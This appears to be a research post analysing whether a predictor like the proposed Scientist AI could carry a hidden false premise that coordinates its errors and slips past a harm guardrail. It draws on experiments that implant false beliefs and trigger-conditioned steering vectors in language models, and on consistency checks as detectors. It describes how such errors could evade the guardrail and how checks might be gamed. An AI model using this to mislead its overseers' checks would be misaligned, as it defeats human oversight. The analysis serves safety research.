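The new answer changes only if it relies on the same parts of the hidden state as the trained answers. A question about the dam's insurance probably shares a general concept of risk with a question about its failure. A question about where the inspector was shares much less, even though the certificate implies an exact answer to it.

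The vectors that Wang and colleagues extracted are consistent with this explanation. Training on safe choices produced a vector that pointed towards words such as "cautious", "lowering" and "reduce", in several languages. Caution is relevant to very many questions, but it contains no fact about a particular dam.

### How much a constant state can carry

Some general states do have specific consequences. Betley and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4.1 to give archaic names when asked for a bird species, and according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the model took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B. Under the criteria in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an answer shows such a persona if, for example, it places the speaker in a year that starts with 18, or treats Queen Victoria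 as the reigning monarch or the telegraph as current technology.

"It is the 19th century" is much closer to a premise than caution is, and a few bird names were enough to suggest it. It can spread because ordinary text already links the period's monarchs, machines and manners, so shifting a model towards the period affects all of them. But the criteria do not test whether the details agree with each other. A model that gave the year as 1810 in one answer and named Victoria as queen in another would pass both times, although her reign began in 1837. A model reasoning from a premise with exact consequences would have to get such combinations right.

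The certificate has no ready-made bundle of this kind. For the state to hide a premise about one dam, it would have to take effect only when that dam comes up.

A constant vector can do this to some extent. Wang and colleagues trained one to make Gemma choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. Although they added the same vector at the same position every time, the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original attention queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

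The rule did not spread, however. On questions designed to reveal whether the model knew about its trigger, it did worse than before training. Finetuning the weights also failed this test, so the limit may not be specific to vectors. Still, the vector that produced general caution also changed how the model described itself, while the vector that encoded an exact condition affected only the behaviour it was trained on.

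Document training also leaves a constant state, which seems to contain the subject of the claim more than the claim itself. Slocum and colleagues averaged the changes that training had made to a small Qwen model's hidden states over 2,000 passages of unrelated web text. Many of the words decoded from this average concerned the implanted claim, and adding more of it made the model write text like the training documents. But trained models mentioned the claim about as often when asked to name a false statement they had recently learned as when asked for a true one. Mixing more web pages into the training shrank the constant state but left the belief largely intact. The constant state, which is active at every question, is therefore probably not the part of the network that treats the claim as true.

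Jumle's steering experiments with a dog's name suggest the same conclusion. The most specific premise that a single vector carried in these studies was the identity of a famous city, and that vector had an effect only where the city's codename appeared.

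## What the limit means for a predictor that might hide a false assumption

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a predictor meant to be reliable enough for people to use in judging whether an AI system's outputs are safe. The argument for its safety depends on coordinated errors being rare, and an unstated false premise is the easiest way for errors to become coordinated. The experiments on stored facts are therefore relevant to this argument, although none tested such a predictor.

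### Why matching errors should be rare

In the proposed design, a guardrail checks each answer before the system releases it. The guardrail has the same predictor estimate how likely a specified harm, H, is if the system releases the answer and how likely H is if it releases nothing. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

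The formal rule compares log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

added risk = max(0, logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold))

Q is the predictor's probability, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a chosen threshold. A premise that made the whole world look safer would not necessarily evade this rule, because it could lower both log-odds by the same amount and leave their difference unchanged. The premise has to concern the effect of releasing answers, as "this chatbot's replies do no harm" does.

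Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. They consider only harms that require many underestimates of risk or very large underestimates. Their argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

They then group predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. They expect R_shell to be tiny, because a predictor can be wrong in a vast number of ways and almost none of them support one particular harmful plan.

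Training could still make dangerous predictors more common. The design forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers, so training has no direct reason to favour the dangerous ones, but it might do so by accident. C_bad is the most by which training multiplies their share within any band. The theorem is then

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

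The proof only adds up the bands. Showing that both factors are small is the hard part, and Bengio and colleagues offer informal arguments for it.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. The chatbot would have to make each user gradually more vulnerable, and the guardrail would have to misjudge its replies as safe again and again. Suppose this takes 100 misjudgments for each of 100 users, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be

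0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio (2025) made the same point using the game of Go in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in 100 is good at each of 100 turns, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10^−200.

### One cause for ten thousand errors

Errors that share a cause are not independent. If a single premise produces all 10,000 misjudgments, the relevant probability is that the network contains the premise, and this doesn't shrink as the number of errors grows. Suppose building a premise into the network requires 40 yes-or-no choices to come out one way. The chance is 2^−40, or about 10^−12, whether the harm takes ten errors or 10,000. The Go example has the same weakness, because a program that plays well can win a second game without another event of probability 10^−200.

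Bengio and colleagues say that the figure 10^−20,000 is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that are dangerous, whatever makes their errors coincide. The objection therefore does not affect the theorem, but it removes the most striking reason to believe that R_shell is small.

Their appendix gives a more detailed bound, which shows where the objection applies:

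share of dangerous predictors in a band ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N_H − d × Ψ)

Here d is the number of ways predictors in the band can differ, roughly the number of possible questions. Ψ measures how much rarer the dangerous patterns become with each added dimension, and N_H is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. K_μ allows for a starting distribution that happens to favour dangerous predictors, and K allows for training that favours them.

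A further quantity, m_H, is the effective number of independent errors that must occur together. A premise behind all 10,000 misjudgments would reduce m_H from 10,000 towards 1. Surprisingly, this alone does not weaken the simplest version of the argument, which treats all directions of error as equally likely. There a predictor is dangerous if at least a share v of its total squared error falls in the m_H harmful directions, and the probability of this is at most

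exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v / b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − b)) and b = m_H / d

If d is 10,000 and v is one half, this gives about 10^−3,500 for 100 harmful directions and about 10^−8,500 for one. Random error is even less likely to be concentrated in one direction than in 100.

Networks err more in some directions than in others. Their answers share weights, so one small change can alter thousands of answers together. In the experiments with implanted beliefs, the simplest possible change to each weight matrix was enough to make a model treat a false claim as true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent d × Ψ can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which predictors change a lot while their loss barely changes. A premise would lie in such a direction if it altered many answers that training seldom checks and few that it checks often. The design is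 meant to prevent this by giving safety questions a minimum weight in training, but how flat these directions would be in a real predictor is an empirical question.

The claim that R_shell is small is also hard to test. The paper proposes sampling many independently initialized or trained predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. If 1,000 predictors sampled from one band included no dangerous ones, the true share of dangerous predictors in that band could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

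Bengio and colleagues discuss a hidden common cause, a predictor that gives too much weight to the hypothesis that a malicious agent explains its data. They argue that such a predictor would still have to be accurate almost everywhere else, and that training could favour it only through accidental clues in the loss. They add that if the data did support this hypothesis, the honest posterior would predict that the agent would do harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

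That last reply depends on the explanation reaching the predictor's estimates of harm. A network that acted on the explanation in some answers but not in its harm estimates would be more dangerous than one that applied it everywhere, so incomplete spread does not always make the predictor safer.

### What incomplete spread takes away

For most premises, though, failing to combine facts makes the deception harder, because each extra answer the harm requires again lowers the chance that the deception works. Let s be the probability that a premise reaches any one of the required answers, and N the number of those answers. If the answers are independent, the premise reaches all of them with probability s^N. Bengio and colleagues do not make this calculation, and nobody has measured s for a premise in a predictor like theirs. The table uses three values from Shi's tests of Qwen2.5 7B and adds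 a hypothetical model that almost never fails.

| s | Where the value comes from | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | new fact, plain finetuning | 6 × 10^−6 | 5 × 10^−53 | 10^−5,229 |
| 0.54 | the model's own facts | 0.002 | 2 × 10^−27 | 10^−2,676 |
| 0.71 | new fact, written with LEGIBLE | 0.03 | 10^−15 | 10^−1,487 |
| 0.99 | hypothetical | 0.90 | 0.37 | 10^−44 |

For a 50% chance of reaching all 10,000 answers, s would have to be about 0.99993. On these assumptions, a network relying on a single premise would almost never carry out the chatbot plan, even if it were much better at combining facts than any in the table.

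The results are very sensitive to s. Shi's 95% interval for plain finetuning runs from 0.24 to 0.36, so the result for ten answers could be anywhere from 6 × 10^−7 to 4 × 10^−5. A bigger problem is that the calculation again assumes independence, this time between the answers that a premise affects.

That assumption is wrong, and it errs on the unsafe side. Questions that use the same fact often depend on the same hidden state, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Shi checked whether the hidden state at the phrase for the middle term was closer to the new entity than to the old one through most of the layers that later steps draw on. Models trained with three ordinary methods answered 36–45% of the questions correctly when it was, and 14–24% when it was not.

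If s varies from one premise to another, the average of s^N is never lower than (average s)^N, and it can be far higher. Suppose 30% of premises reach every answer and the rest reach none. The chance that a premise reaches all ten answers is then 30%, but it would be about six in a million if every premise had s = 0.3. The 10,000 judgments about the chatbot are also variations on one question, so a premise that reaches one of them will probably reach many others. If they amount to 20 distinct kinds of question and the premise reaches each kind with an independent probability of 0.9, it reaches all of them 12% of the time.

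The guardrail's questions may not require the predictor to combine many facts either, because they ask about harm directly. If the premise is "this chatbot's replies do no harm", the network needs only that one stored claim to answer a question about any reply, and Shi found that models can nearly always state a newly trained fact when asked for it. A premise about a dam certificate, by contrast, has to pass through several steps before it affects a decision about safety. The premise about the chatbot would hardly be unstated, since the predictor would say something close to it in every answer. People could also test the predictor on old conversations in which the chatbot is known to have harmed someone.

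A harmful plan could succeed even if the predictor made some judgments correctly, because the definition of a dangerous predictor sets a limit on total added risk. If 100 answers offered an opportunity, any 30 were enough, and the false premise affected each independently with probability 0.30, the plan would succeed slightly more than half the time.

Finally, the network could store the false answers one by one. The original counting argument would then apply again, unless the training data supplied all the false answers, as the 40,000 generated documents about a single falsehood may have done. Scientist AI would record such documents as claims that someone made, and the predictor would have to weigh each claim against the other evidence. If the predictor still accepted the falsehood, the honest posterior itself might be wrong. The theorem does not cover that case because it measures safety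 relative to that posterior.

So s^N is a reason to expect that a predictor will have trouble consistently applying a hidden premise whose effects are many, varied and several steps away, but it is little reassurance about a premise one step from the guardrail's question.

### No memory, and reasoning on paper

The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it has to retrieve or rebuild the premise each time. It also cannot use a mistake in one answer to improve the next, or adjust later answers to hide the mistake.

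One weakness of the design is that the context the guardrail receives may include a history of earlier questions. A predictor that reads this history could match its answers to what the system has already released, using facts in its input instead of facts in its weights. Models are much better at combining facts from the prompt than from memory. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), which tests both, every model correctly combined two facts 100% of the time when the prompt contained them, but only 37–64% of the time from memory. For chains of four or more facts, the rate from memory was at most 12%. However, anyone can read a history in the prompt, so people could inspect whatever coordinated the answers.

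Scientist AI can also reason in writing. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities. The statements supply the intermediate steps that a single forward pass often misses, which would help the system reason from a false premise as much as from a true one.

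It would also force the premise into the open. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the inspector certified the dam". If the predictor gives this statement a probability near 1, the false certificate is there for an auditor to read. If it gives the honest figure of at most 0.10, the written average for the dam's failure is at least

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.182

which is close to the honest answer of 0.20. The premise can lower the estimate to 0.02 only by showing itself or by staying out of the calculation.

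The false premise might never appear in an explanation. The Explainer must consider whether a claim is true when the question involves someone making it, but nobody has claimed that an invented certificate exists. Even if the Explainer never proposes the premise as a statement, the premise can still affect the forward passes in which the predictor judges other statements. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations. They argue that a misleading explanation would break the rules of probability somewhere, and that training penalizes this. That is reasonable to expect if the premise affects only some of the answers, but a premise that affected all of them would create no such contradictions, so training could penalize it only for disagreeing with the data.

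### Checking answers against each other

An outside checker can look for the same contradictions after training. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this method for systems whose individual answers people cannot verify. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check cannot show which.

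Fluri and colleagues found GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to be very inconsistent forecasters. The models sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. The paper suggests that consistency checks could also catch lies, if truthful answers are easier to keep consistent. Shi's results only partly support this assumption. A model's own facts spread further than false ones added by plain finetuning, but false facts added with LEGIBLE spread further than the model's own, so the advantage comes from how training stored a fact, not from whether it is true.

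Their tests of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, found many inconsistencies that involved no deception. The program scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game, yet the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions. It changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them, or about 180 positions. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so a checker who picks questions at random will miss most failures.

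Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a violation when the trader's guaranteed profit is at least 0.01 units. The profit is about that large when a forecaster gives 50% and 60% to two outcomes and exactly one must happen. The table shows five of their ten checks on questions from prediction markets. The violation rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The last column shows how closely inconsistency tracked the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, across all the forecasters they tested.

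| What must hold | Violations by o1-mini (%) | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58 | 0.60 |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56 | 0.57 |
| A claim is no likelier than something it implies | 27 | 0.51 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 41 | 0.92 |
| P(A) is the weighted average over B and not-B | 47 | 0.20 |

The rules in the third and fifth rows exposed the false dam certificate. A model with no hidden premise broke them 27% and 47% of the time, so a few violations would not stand out, though their size might. The measure gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1, where a guardrail's estimates of rare harms would lie. For example, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation yield a profit of 0.010, while 0.02 and 0.88, whose sum is also 0.10 away from 1, yield 0.045.

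The conditional check's correlation with accuracy was 0.92, but it fell to 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. On those questions, forecasters that violated the negation check more often were slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can pass the checks on negation, paraphrase and weighted averages by answering 50% to everything.

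Training a predictor to pass such checks could make matters worse. Scientist AI's training removes inconsistencies as well as fitting data. If the predictor wrongly gives 0.02 for the dam's failure and correctly gives 0.10 for the inspector's presence, raising the first number removes the contradiction, but so does raising the second to 1. The rules of probability don't favour correcting the false answer over corrupting the true one. The repair method that Paleka and colleagues tested moves inconsistent forecasts towards each other, so it would do some of both. Fitting the data should usually favour the true answer, but where data are scarce, consistency training might spread a false premise to answers it had not yet affected. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate. Keeping some kinds of check out of training would keep them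 useful as tests, since the gains did not reliably carry over from one kind to another.

### Telling a planted premise from an ordinary failure

Models with no false premise can also fail to combine facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models answered nearly all of the single steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in the first wording. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, "Denmark", when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Shi's edited models made the same kind of error, so it isn't evidence of a planted fact.

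A planted fact might be detectable because the model fails on it more often than usual. Suppose a checker suspects the certificate and asks 50 questions that require combining it with another fact. If the predictor treats the certificate like an established fact, at Shi's rate of 54%, about 27 answers should fit it. If the predictor treats it like a fact added by plain finetuning, at 30%, about 15 should. A checker who labels a fact as planted when fewer than 21 answers fit would wrongly suspect an established fact about 3% of the time and miss a planted one about 5% of the time.

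In practice the test would be much weaker, because those error rates assume that the 50 answers are independent, and answers that rely on the same hidden state would be correlated. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.1, the 50 questions would provide about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. Asking about the certificate in many different settings would help more than asking many similar questions.

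The checker would also need to know the honest rate, which has no single value. GPT-4o's rate ranged from about 6% to 85%, depending on whether a year or a country linked the facts, and the small models that Karmim and colleagues trained scored close to zero on people who appeared only in single facts. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies found such failures unstable across subjects and settings. So a rate of 30% could be alarming for one kind of question and better than normal for another.

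The checker could estimate the honest rate by asking the same questions about other dams whose certificates are on record. This controls for the type of question but adds uncertainty. If the comparison also used 50 questions, the expected gap of 12 answers would have a standard error of about five, even if the answers were independent. The comparison dams would have to be about as familiar to the predictor as the suspect one, because a model might combine facts about a famous dam much more often than facts about an obscure one, whether or not either certificate was real.

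The content of the errors is more informative than their number. After finetuning had taught Qwen2.5 7B that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, a version trained with extra practice questions gave "Russian" as the official language of her country, which would be correct without the edit. A planted premise that fails to spread should consistently produce errors that match the model's old knowledge, whereas an ordinary failure to combine facts could produce many different wrong answers.

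In the dam example, a checker would get the answers that the inspector was probably out of town, the register has no new entry, the insurer's price has not changed, and the dam has a 2% chance of failing. The first three answers all describe a dam that nobody has certified. Several answers pointing to one alternative would be stronger evidence than the same number of scattered errors. To see the pattern, the checker needs to ask enough questions related to the suspicious answer, but doesn't need to guess the premise in advance.

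The pattern would show that the predictor had failed to connect a premise with the rest of its knowledge, but not that the premise was false. If an inspector really had certified the dam last week, and the predictor had learned this from one or two reports, its answers might be split in the same way. To tell the cases apart, the checker would have to search the training data. Scientist AI's training records are all supposed to be marked as observations or as someone's claims, with the source and date of each claim, so a real certificate should have left a record there. If the certificate was invented, the search would find nothing to justify the 2%.
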